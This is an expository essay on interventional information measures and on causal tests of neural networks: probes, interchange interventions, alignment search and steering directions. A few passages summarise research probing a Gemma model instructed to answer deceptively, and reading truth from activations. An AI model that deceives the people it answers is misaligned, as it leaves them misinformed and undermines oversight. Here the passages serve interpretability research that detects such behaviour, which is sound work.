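Suppose an experimenter sets the first card's bit at random in 10% of runs, and somebody analyses all the runs together. If the colleague copied the first card, the bits always match, so the conditional entropy of one given the other is 0 and the bound guarantees zero error in the runs where the experimenter intervened. If the clerk wrote the coin on both cards, the bits match in 95% of runs and the conditional entropy is about 0.29 bits. The bound then allows an error of up to 2.9 bits in the randomised runs, where the true error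 is 1 bit, the maximum for a single bit.

Rare interventions are easier to miss. If the experimenter randomises only 1% of runs, the conditional entropy in the common-cause story falls to about 0.045 bits, which is low enough to suggest an approximate natural latent. The error in the randomised runs is still 1 bit. The combined error would have to be below 0.0001 bits to guarantee an error below 0.01 bits in those runs.

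The half about mediation is less secure. It holds if the latent stays natural for every choice of weights, since those choices include putting all the weight on one component. The post also claims a stronger version, in which the error only has to be small and have zero gradient at the actual weights, but this fails if the gradient is zero only at that point. Suppose the colleague copies the bit in half of the runs and writes its opposite in the other half. The cards are independent in the combined data, so an empty latent is natural with no error. Copying in 51% of runs instead of 50% adds only 0.0003 bits of error, and the gradient at 50% is zero. But within each half of the runs, the cards share a full bit that the empty latent leaves out. The mistake in the proof is to replace an average over one component with averages over all of them in turn.

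A commenter on the post explains why it helps to vary the weights widely. If a collection of images is 99% cars and 1% apples, an approximate latent may describe little more than cars. Requiring it to work for any proportion of cars and apples leaves only what they have in common, such as redness. Similarly, if a latent must work for any proportion of randomised runs, a large number of undisturbed runs can't mask its failure under intervention.

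Imperfect copying complicates the test because it can produce a conditional entropy of 0.29 bits without interventions. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* obtains the same distribution from noise that replaces one copy with an independent fair bit 10% of the time. For some kinds of data, the error can't be small even without interventions. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* considers pairs of normally distributed observables under the weaker, stochastic redundancy condition. As the observables become almost identical, the best latent still has a mediation or redundancy error of about 0.2 bits. A useful test should therefore check whether intervening increases the error, not just whether the combined error is close to zero.

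This comparison is simple if the experimenter recorded which runs were randomised, because they can then analyse those runs separately without the theorem. The theorem is useful when nobody recorded this, but it still requires that somebody intervened in some of the runs.

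## Information measures computed over interventions

Mediation, redundancy, sufficiency and the ordinary bottleneck all use information measures calculated for the undisturbed system. One can instead calculate the same measures under intervention, by setting the cause at random and measuring how much knowing its value reduces uncertainty about the effect. Confounding then no longer raises a summary's score, and one can still give up a little accuracy for a shorter summary.

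### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define the causal entropy of Y for X as the average entropy that Y has after somebody sets X. To take this average, one must choose the probability p*(x) of setting X to each value. The causal information gain is the drop from Y's undisturbed entropy:

I_c(Y | do(X)) = H(Y) − the sum over x of p*(x) · H(Y | do(X = x)).

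In their example, warm weather and advertising both raise an ice-cream shop's sales, and warm weather also brings out people in shorts. The mutual information with sales is 0.56 bits for the number of people in shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising. An owner who ranked the two by mutual information would try to get more people to wear shorts. The causal information gain is zero for shorts, which have no effect on sales, and 0.41 bits for advertising.

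Causal information gain depends on how much uncertainty remains after an intervention, so it can miss a large change in the outcome. Suppose 30% of patients recover without a drug that nobody takes yet, and 70% would recover with it. The entropy of recovery is 0.88 bits either way, so the drug's causal information gain is zero. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) rejects the average causal effect as a measure of control, but a doctor would want to know that effect, which here is 40 percentage points. The gain is negative if setting X makes Y less predictable than leaving the system alone.

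These oddities come from using the undisturbed entropy as the baseline. They do not affect comparisons between summaries of the same X, because they all share that baseline.

### A bottleneck for control

The causal information bottleneck, which Simoes and colleagues proposed a year later, replaces the prediction term of the ordinary bottleneck with causal information gain. The best summary S minimises

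I(X; S) − β · I_c(Y | do(S)).

Calculating the second term requires a micro-realization. Let q(s | x) be the probability that micro-state x gets the summary s. The intervention decoder, which gives the probability of using x to set the summary to s, is

p*(x | s) = q(s | x) · p*(x) / (the sum over x′ of q(s | x′) · p*(x′)).

Simoes and colleagues make p*(x) uniform. If the summary is not random, setting it to s then means picking uniformly at random from the micro-states with summary s. The natural micro-realization instead weights those micro-states by how often they occur.

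They acknowledge that the effect of changing a temperature may depend on the type of radiator, but reply that their summary is artificial, with no prior way of acting on X, so they can define how an intervention on it works. This is reasonable for a geneticist who can decide which mutations to make, but not for someone who has to use the radiator in the room.

If recorded variables Z account for all the confounding between X and Y (Pearl's "backdoor criterion" gives the exact condition), one can calculate the effect of setting the summary without an experiment:

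P(y | do(s)) = the sum over z of P(z) · the sum over x of P(y | x, z) · p*(x | s).

The nursery's seedlings show how the two bottlenecks can give different results. The nursery's records lack the data this formula needs, since no seedlings on poor soil have tags, but the effects can be calculated from the model in which rich soil adds 0.4 to the probability of flowering.

| Summary | Memory | Information about flowering when seen | Causal information gain when set |
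|---|---|---|---|
| Water plus tag (the sum) | 1.5 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Water only | 1 bit | 0.12 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Tag only | 1 bit | 0.12 bits | 0 |
| Water and tag separately | 2 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.12 bits |

The ordinary bottleneck favours the sum when β is large, but the causal bottleneck never does, because water alone gives twice as much control and takes less memory.

### Mouse genes and two simpler tests

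The main example in the same paper is a mouse gene with four positions where mutations can occur. The outcome is body mass. Laboratory mice are heavier than wild-derived ones and carry different mutations, so the strain confounds the mutations with mass. In the simulated model, the mutations contribute

X₁ + X₂ + (2 − X₃) · X₁ · X₂

to body mass, where each Xᵢ is 1 if position i has a mutation. A mutation at just one of the first two positions adds 1, while mutations at both add 4, or only 3 if the third position is also mutated. The third mutation therefore does nothing by itself but offers partial protection against the other two. The fourth has no effect. The 16 combinations thus fall into four causal classes, with contributions of 0, 1, 3 and 4.

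Simoes and colleagues tested their method on this model and two simpler ones. They varied the weights on memory and control, and allowed the summary as many values as there were causal classes. The method found the causal classes in all three models when all the weight was on control, and kept no information about X when all the weight was on memory. Increasing the weight on control never reduced the causal information gain.

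They then ran the ordinary bottleneck on the same models, again with no penalty for memory. In the first model, whether X is odd or even affects Y and nothing confounds them, so both methods found the same summary. In the second, X₁ and X₂ affect Y only through their sum, and another variable confounds X₁ with Y. The causal bottleneck grouped the settings of X₁ and X₂ by their sum. The ordinary bottleneck merged (0, 0) with (0, 1), which have different effects, and separated (0, 1) from (1, 0), which have the same effect.

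It made both kinds of mistake with the mice too. It gave mice with mutations at the first two positions the same value whether or not they also had the protective third mutation. It used the freed value to single out mice with mutations at only the third and fourth positions, although that combination has no effect on mass. The distinction can help predict mass because the mutations carry information about the strain.

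In these tests, the method corrected for a known confounder. The researchers supplied the causal graph and all the probabilities, so the tests do not show how the method would perform on a real genome.

The success with full weight on control follows from a general result. Simoes and colleagues prove that if the summary has exactly as many values as there are causal classes, the causal partition is the only optimum. Merging micro-states with different effects loses information, just as merging different observational classes does in prediction. The argument works for any p* that gives every micro-state a positive probability. The choice of p* therefore matters when the summary has to merge micro-states with different effects.

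### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel compares descriptions of a whole system using a related measure called effective information. This is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an intervention sets the present state uniformly at random. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) traces the measure to a 2003 paper by Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns. In 2013, Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi proposed that a system shows "causal emergence" if a coarser description has more effective information than the detailed one.

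The following chain is an example.

| Present state | Probability that a is next | Probability that b is next | Probability that c is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a system with three states, a and b each lead to a or b with equal probability, and c always stays the same. If one sets each state a third of the time, all three are equally likely to come next, so the next state has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Once the setting is known, the average entropy falls to 0.67 bits. Effective information is the difference, 0.92 bits. Merging a and b leaves two states that never change. Setting each of these half of the time gives 1 bit, so the coarser description scores higher.

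Hoel explains such gains by splitting the measure into parts:

effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) · log₂ n,

where n is the number of states. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when different states tend to have the same successors. Merging states makes log₂ n smaller, but the first factor can grow enough to compensate. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an example in which the gain is 0.45 bits.

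### Does the gain come from the uniform choice?

In the chain, we set c a third of the time for the detailed description and half the time for the coarse one, so the two scores come from different experiments. If we instead set a and b a quarter of the time each and c half the time, the detailed description also scores 1 bit. By the data-processing inequality, no summary can score higher than the detailed description when both use the same distribution over micro-states.

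The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the theory in a blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that the criticism seemed to reflect a misunderstanding. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) report one of Aaronson's points, that under the observed distribution effective information is ordinary mutual information, which is not higher at a coarser scale. They concede this for the overall measure, but report that emergence appeared in every other combination of causation measure and intervention distribution they tried.

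Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, defends using a separate uniform distribution at each scale. Otherwise, he argues, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. This is a good reason not to weight a coarse state by its number of micro-states, but it does not show that equal weights are right, because the list of states is partly a modelling choice. If we split c into two states that follow each other at random, as a and b do, the detailed description scores 1 bit and the gain from merging disappears, although the merged states behave exactly as before.

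Hoel treats such cases as a failure of the old measure. For a system of eight states in two interchangeable groups of four, he finds no gain in effective information from merging each group. He writes in *Now published*, a post announcing the new theory, that "holes and flaws existed" in the original mathematics. The revised theory scores each description by determinism plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. This score equals effective information divided by log₂ n. Merging each pair in the four-state version of the chain raises it from 0.5 to 1. The revised theory also adds up the gains along a path of increasingly coarse descriptions instead of selecting a single best scale.

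Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution, but says the revised theory does not need one, because gains can appear even under the observed distribution. The four-state chain shows such a gain if it spends equal time in each state. But the information is 1 bit before and after merging, so the whole gain comes from dividing by the logarithm of a smaller number of states. The revised score therefore resembles Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency in measuring how fully a description uses its capacity. Using capacity more fully is a real advantage in a description, but this is a weaker claim than Hoel's, that the coarse scale contributes causation that the detailed scale lacks.

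### What an average can hide

If the original three-state chain is changed so that b leads to c with probability 0.25 and to a and b with probability 0.375 each, the detailed description has 0.709 bits of effective information. Merging a and b gives 0.717 bits, the most of any grouping. But the effect of setting the merged state is ambiguous, because the next state is never c if we set it by choosing a, and is c with probability 0.25 if we choose b. The score uses the average probability, 0.125.

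The revised score would favour this merger more strongly, since it rises from 0.45 to 0.72. Hoel avoids the problem with a separate check. He starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps, and discards any coarse description whose predictions differ at all from the detailed ones. This check, rather than the information score, excludes ambiguous summaries, and it is close to the requirement of strong lumpability. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) similarly requires a usable summary to reproduce the dynamics with little error, and reports that later work also requires it to predict the micro-states to a set accuracy.

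The connection between an average score and ambiguity can be made exact. Let D(x) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P(y | do(x)) and P(y | do(s)), where s is the summary of x. Replacing the micro-states with the summary loses

loss = the sum over x of p*(x) · D(x),

so D(x) ≤ loss / p*(x) for each micro-state. A loss of zero rules out ambiguity among all the micro-states that p* includes. A small loss says little about a micro-state that p* makes rare.

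Suppose we summarise a control panel's 200 settings as 100 "on" settings and 100 "off" settings. All the "on" settings light a lamp except one faulty setting, which leaves it dark, as the "off" settings do. With uniform interventions, the summary keeps 0.96 of the 1 bit of control that the full panel provides. But a remote control that always uses the faulty setting would never light the lamp. To guarantee that no setting has a divergence above 0.1 bits, the information loss must be at most 0.0005 bits. The worst-case abstraction error would detect the fault.

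The distribution p* can also determine which micro-states a summary merges. Suppose three treatments save 10%, 50% and 90% of patients, and the summary can have only two values. If p* gives the first two treatments 45% each and the third 10%, merging the second and third loses 0.04 bits, while merging the first and second loses 0.13. The best summary therefore does not distinguish the two most effective treatments. If the first and third treatments swap weights, merging the first and second is better.

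Neither the records nor a causal model can settle this choice. Records show how often each treatment occurred, which may differ from how often people will choose it in future. A causal model gives the result of each intervention but not how often anyone will carry it out. Simoes and colleagues (2023) say that p* should match the interventions one intends to perform. This works for a hospital with a fixed plan, but a hospital that wants to use the summary to choose its treatments does not yet know p*. If it takes p* from its past practice, it may merge the best treatment with a worse one because it has seldom used the best one.

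## Probes and interventions as evidence about neural networks

A researcher can read and overwrite any number inside a neural network while it runs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that this allows much stricter tests of claims about networks than of claims about weather, brains or economies. Even so, observational and interventional evidence about networks often disagree, because researchers usually make claims about only part of a network's state, and the rest can act as a confounder.

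### One layer and two units

Each layer of a neural network is a list of numbers, called activations, that the network computes from the previous layer. In a language model, each layer has such a list for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. The text affects the output only through these numbers, so the complete state of a layer determines the probabilities of the next token. Those probabilities are therefore the same whether we observe that state or set it.

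For a single unit, the two can differ. The input determines both the unit and the rest of the layer, so they usually correlate even though neither affects the other. The rest of the layer can therefore confound the relationship between the unit and the output, as resistance did for the drug and survival.

Suppose a network classifies film reviews, half of which are positive. One of its layers has two units, A and B, which are both 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The next layer takes only A as input, and the network outputs "good" if A is 1.

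| Values | Probability of "good" when seen | Probability of "good" when set |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier that reads only B can identify positive reviews perfectly, yet setting B has no effect. As with the two dials that always agreed, we can't tell which unit the network uses by observing undisturbed runs. Here we can tell from the wiring, but in a large network a unit's effect passes through many later layers, so researchers usually have to intervene to find it.

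### Probing

A probe is a classifier that reads a concept from activations. To train a linear probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on them, and records the activation vector h of each token at one layer. The researcher then chooses a weight vector w so that

1 / (1 + exp(−h · w))

is close to 1 for tokens from texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others, and checks the result on new texts. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and h · w measures how far h lies along it.

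Probing is an observational method. Geiger and colleagues note that using arbitrarily powerful probes amounts to measuring the mutual information between the concept and the activations, while using restricted probes measures how easy that information is to extract. A powerful probe can succeed just because the layer still retains information from the text, so its success does not guarantee that the activations it reads affect the model's behaviour.

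Even when the information does matter, its purpose can be unclear. If a probe can predict a later event in a story that a model is writing, the model may be planning that event or, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes, the same information may just help it predict the current words.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The method removes that information from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the method showed that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters for the task.

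### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim, about how a network computes its answer. The claim is stated as a small algorithm whose variables each correspond to a part of the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the procedure with addition, where the claim is that one part of the model stores whether to carry a one.

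1. Run the model on a source input, "30 + 47", and record the activations of that part.
2. Run the model on a base input, "17 + 25", but overwrite the part with the recorded activations.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The carry changes from 1 to 0, so the answer changes from 42 to 32.
4. Check whether the model also answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. It measures interventional consistency for one kind of intervention and compares only the final outputs. The new activations come from the source run, so the part takes values that also occur in normal use, although their combination with the network's other activations may be new.

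Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that passes every such test. It takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The corresponding algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results. Four units in the first hidden layer hold the result for the first pair, and another four do so for the second.

Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If we overwrite the second group of units with their values for an input that ends in two triangles, the network outputs "true", as if both pairs matched. There are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each group of units, and 531,441 when both groups receive new values from separate sources. The network and the algorithm agree in every case.

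### Searching for the right directions

In networks that nobody built by hand, a concept is often spread over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many concepts. Distributed alignment search therefore swaps directions instead of units. If P projects a vector onto the chosen directions, the swap replaces the base activations with

h(base) + P · (h(source) − h(base)).

Distributed alignment search starts from random directions. After each swap, it compares the model's output with the algorithm's and adjusts the directions to reduce the mismatch, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Unlike a probe, which is trained on labels for the concept in the text, the search is trained on the output the model should produce after a swap.

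In the film example, the activations (A, B) are (0, 0) for a negative base review and (1, 1) for a positive source review. Swapping along A gives (1, 0), and the output changes to "good". Swapping along B gives (0, 1), and the output stays "bad". Swapping along the diagonal, which weights both units equally, gives (1, 1), and the output is again "good". A probe would do equally well with all three directions. The search would reject B but would not distinguish between A and the diagonal.

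Geiger and colleagues also report a network that learned the shape task from examples. Its weights did not reveal how it worked, but the search found a rotation of its activations under which the algorithm described the network.

The benchmark applies the same test to larger models. One of its tasks uses multiple-choice science questions to distinguish two variables, the position of the right answer and the letter that labels it. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, labeled D, in the base question and the second option, labeled K, in the source question. If we swap in only the position from the source question, the model should answer B, the label of the second option in the base question. If we swap in only the letter, it should answer K.

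The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The first figure is the average over layers and the second is the accuracy at the best layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large collection.

| What researchers swap | Letter | Position | Carry in addition |
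|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Selected units | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Selected features of a sparse autoencoder | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation vector of a token | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

Swapping the whole vector works perfectly for the letter in the best layer but less well for the position, because it moves everything the vector contains. Distributed alignment search has the highest averages. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, because no other method learned its directions from the algorithm. The features do worse than ordinary units, even though they are supposed to match human concepts more closely.

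In the most interesting failure, Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs that Llama stores a carry, although it answers 96% of the additions correctly. They suggest that the model may add in some other way, or may store the carry in a form that no set of directions captures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this part of the benchmark from non-linear methods, though a very flexible method can itself perform some of the computation it attributes to the model. A probe could not settle the question, because the carry is a simple function of the two final digits. A flexible probe that can recover those digits can also recover the carry, even if the model never computes it.

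### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A direction that detects a concept can also be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared the two uses for 500 concepts at two layers of each of two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

They measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. To measure steering, they had the model respond to instructions and asked another language model to rate the presence of the concept, the relevance of the response and its fluency, each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one very low rating pulls the score down. They tuned the steering strength on half of the instructions and computed the score on the other half.

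| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Written instructions to a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

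The first three methods are statistically indistinguishable at detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The steering scores measure useful control rather than causal effect alone, so a direction that changes the text drastically but makes it incoherent also scores close to zero.

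One reason probes steer worse than differences in averages may be that they favour less noisy units, whether or not the next layer uses those units. In a variant of the film example, suppose A and B each rise by 1 when the concept is present, but also contain independent noise, with variance 4 in A and 1 in B. The best linear probe weights each unit by the inverse of its noise variance, so B gets four times the weight of A. Steering a distance of 1 along this direction raises A by only 0.24. The difference in averages weights both units equally, so steering the same distance raises A by 0.71, although this direction detects the concept slightly less well (0.74 against 0.79).

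Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, find a similar pattern in four language models and 50 concepts. They approximate the effect of a small push along a direction v by

change in the probability of the concept's words ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the change the push makes to the model's score for each word in its vocabulary, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

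- The first factor, capacity, is large if the push changes the output at all. For unit B in the film example it is zero.
- The second, responsiveness, is small if the concept's words have almost no probability in the current text, or already have nearly all of it.
- The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's words over others. It can be negative, in which case the direction suppresses its own concept.

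Capacity is concentrated in a few directions, typically about 1% of the available dimensions. Differences in averages had 26% more capacity than probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Much of the gap in *AxBench* may therefore come from which direction a probe uses among those that detect a concept about equally well.

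All three factors depend on the text, so the same direction can promote a concept in one passage and suppress it in another. The claim "this direction causes the concept" is therefore incomplete without specifying a range of texts.

### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, collected both observational and interventional evidence on the same autoencoder features. For each feature, they applied the model's final output step to the feature's direction and listed the 20 tokens that the direction favoured most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability and rank of the list's top token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

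They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. High scores on both measures rarely occurred together. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Two features show the contrast:

- A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering did nothing recognisable, and strong steering made the model repeat "school".
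- A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Low input scores are weak evidence that a feature detects nothing. A feature that responds to "primary" and promotes "school" would score poorly, because the score requires the two lists of tokens to match. This may be why features in the middle layers scored low on both measures.

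Removing features with low output scores raised the average steering score on the *AxBench* concepts from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published. Each concept is also paired with only one feature, so the filter removes the difficult concepts too. The result shows that a brief intervention can predict which features will steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also defends the method, replying to *AxBench* that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The choice of feature still matters, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice.

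Tiwari and colleagues broke a probe into features. The probe is used to predict whether a factual statement is true from a Gemma 2 model instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each matches the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

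They then deleted groups of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. Deleting 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13% of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. But deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones.

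The separation is less sharp than these figures suggest. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, deleting the shared features changed 12% of answers and deleting the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Sensitivity is also a causal measure, because it estimates the effect of a small intervention, so it was likely to select features with larger effects. Deleting the shared features did not make the model more honest. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", whichever was correct.

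### When steering fails

A direction that decodes a concept but does not steer the model's output may resemble unit B, but there are other explanations. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, interventions that kept the text fluent mostly raised the probability of words that were already likely. About 94.5% of the added probability went to the top 2.5% of tokens. Steering towards a concept may therefore have no visible effect in a text where the concept's words are unlikely, even if the direction affects the output in other texts.

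An experiment may also leave little room for an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth with perfect accuracy, but small pushes along its direction had no effect in two of the experimental conditions. In one of them, the model gave no truthful answers without steering, so the test could only have detected an increase. It still gave none in 1,000 trials at each steering strength, which limits any increase to about 0.3 percentage points. This is strong evidence that those pushes do not substantially increase truthful answers in that condition, but it does not show that the model never uses the direction.

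Another direction for the same concept may also steer the model better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicts between instructions in Llama 3.1, such as a request for structured data and a request for plain text. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 at steering. The average of several probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight tests. Success rates can mislead too. One setting reached a raw score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

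Directions learned from observation sometimes steer a model's behavior. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for answer correctness on 200 questions and tested it on another 617. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points, while random and orthogonal directions had no significant effect. Five other models also responded more to the learned direction than to these controls. The controls are needed because almost any large enough push changes a model's behavior in some way.

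### What probes are good for

Probes have advantages over interventions. After recording a model's activations, researchers can train probes for many concepts without running the model again, whereas an interchange intervention requires a new run for each pair of inputs and an algorithm to compare the model with. Probes also suit claims about what a network represents rather than what it uses. For example, both A and B have a layer that contains the sentiment of a review, so someone who only wants to know the sentiment can read it from either network.

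Steering, by contrast, can't show what a network represents. Suppose the film network has a third unit, C, that is always 0, and the network answers "good" if either A or C is 1. Setting C to 1 makes every answer "good", although C carries no information about the review. The feature that made Gemma write about hair may be similar, since it did not respond to the words it promoted. An interchange intervention on C would not change the answer, because C is 0 in every source run. A part passes an interchange test only if it carries the information and affects the output.

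*Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore recommends combining readout with steering, as a stronger test than either alone. Probes can also help find candidates for intervention. Deleting features changed 17.6% of answers when Tiwari and colleagues chose them by how much they contributed to the probe's readings on actual statements, compared with 6.1% when they chose them only by how well they matched the probe's direction. The selection by contribution used no information about the model's output.

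In a well-known early success, Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two methods to study a small language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never shown a board, but probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations until the probes indicated a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board. Only non-linear probes worked well in this study, which labelled each disc as black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes succeed if the labels say whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The first linear probes had therefore failed because of the labels, even though the activations contained the information.

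## What a passed intervention test leaves undecided

When a network passes an interchange test, the result depends partly on choices the researcher made beforehand, such as the map that locates a variable in the network's activations.

### Maps flexible enough to match anything

Distributed alignment search usually looks only for directions, which assumes that the network encodes each variable linearly. Beckers and Halpern's definitions do not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations. They prove that any algorithm for a task then passes as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

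- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from other inputs, as interchange interventions do.

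In the addition example, "17 + 25" produces distinct activations, so a flexible map can send them to coordinates that include the correct carry, even if the network never computes one. When a researcher changes the carry from 1 to 0, the inverse map can send the altered coordinates to activations that make the network answer 32, so the network can pass the test even if only the map computes the carry.

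Such maps can be found in practice, as Sutter and colleagues showed by training some. Their main task with language models uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. On models with random weights, which cannot do the task, non-linear maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. A linear map came close to that accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

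The maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples. Random networks provide another check, because if a kind of map also succeeds on them, its success on a trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

The usual reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, but this restriction needs justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them too restrictive. It cites small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but reports no known example of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable this way. The lack of examples is weak evidence for linearity, since most researchers have searched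 with linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that the linear map's accuracy followed the model's progress, but they admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions does not rule out false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

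Suppose a language model records the gender of a sentence's subject in one coordinate, as −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A second coordinate controls the verb. Negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Gender has no effect on the verb.

With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, we can swap along the diagonal, which weights both coordinates equally. The difference between the states is (4, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding this to the base state gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are". If we exchange the base and source, the new state is (0, −3), and the model writes "is". Both results agree with the absurd rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

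A swap along a single direction can move the verb coordinate by at most half the difference in gender. If the gender values were −1 and 1, the swap could bring the verb coordinate only to 0, the boundary between the two verbs. A linear map that can also stretch the space does not have this limit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists if the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart along one direction, and if a different direction steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

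They found a map of this kind for the gender rule in a Pythia model, and another for the carry in Llama 3.1. Rotations alone had not located the carry reliably, but adding a linear adjustment to two dimensions gave high interchange accuracy. Deleting those two dimensions reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. Addition therefore seems to depend little on them, though the researchers note that networks can compensate for deleted parts.

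The layout of the activations supports the same conclusion. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but moving the activations along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. In contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

Researchers disagree about when such a combination is an illusion. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues earlier described swaps that use a direction with no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such a direction. The film network supports this reply, because the diagonal through A and B includes the inert unit B, yet both units carry the review's sentiment. The combination of gender and number is harder to defend because the two directions carry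 different information.

### States the network never reaches

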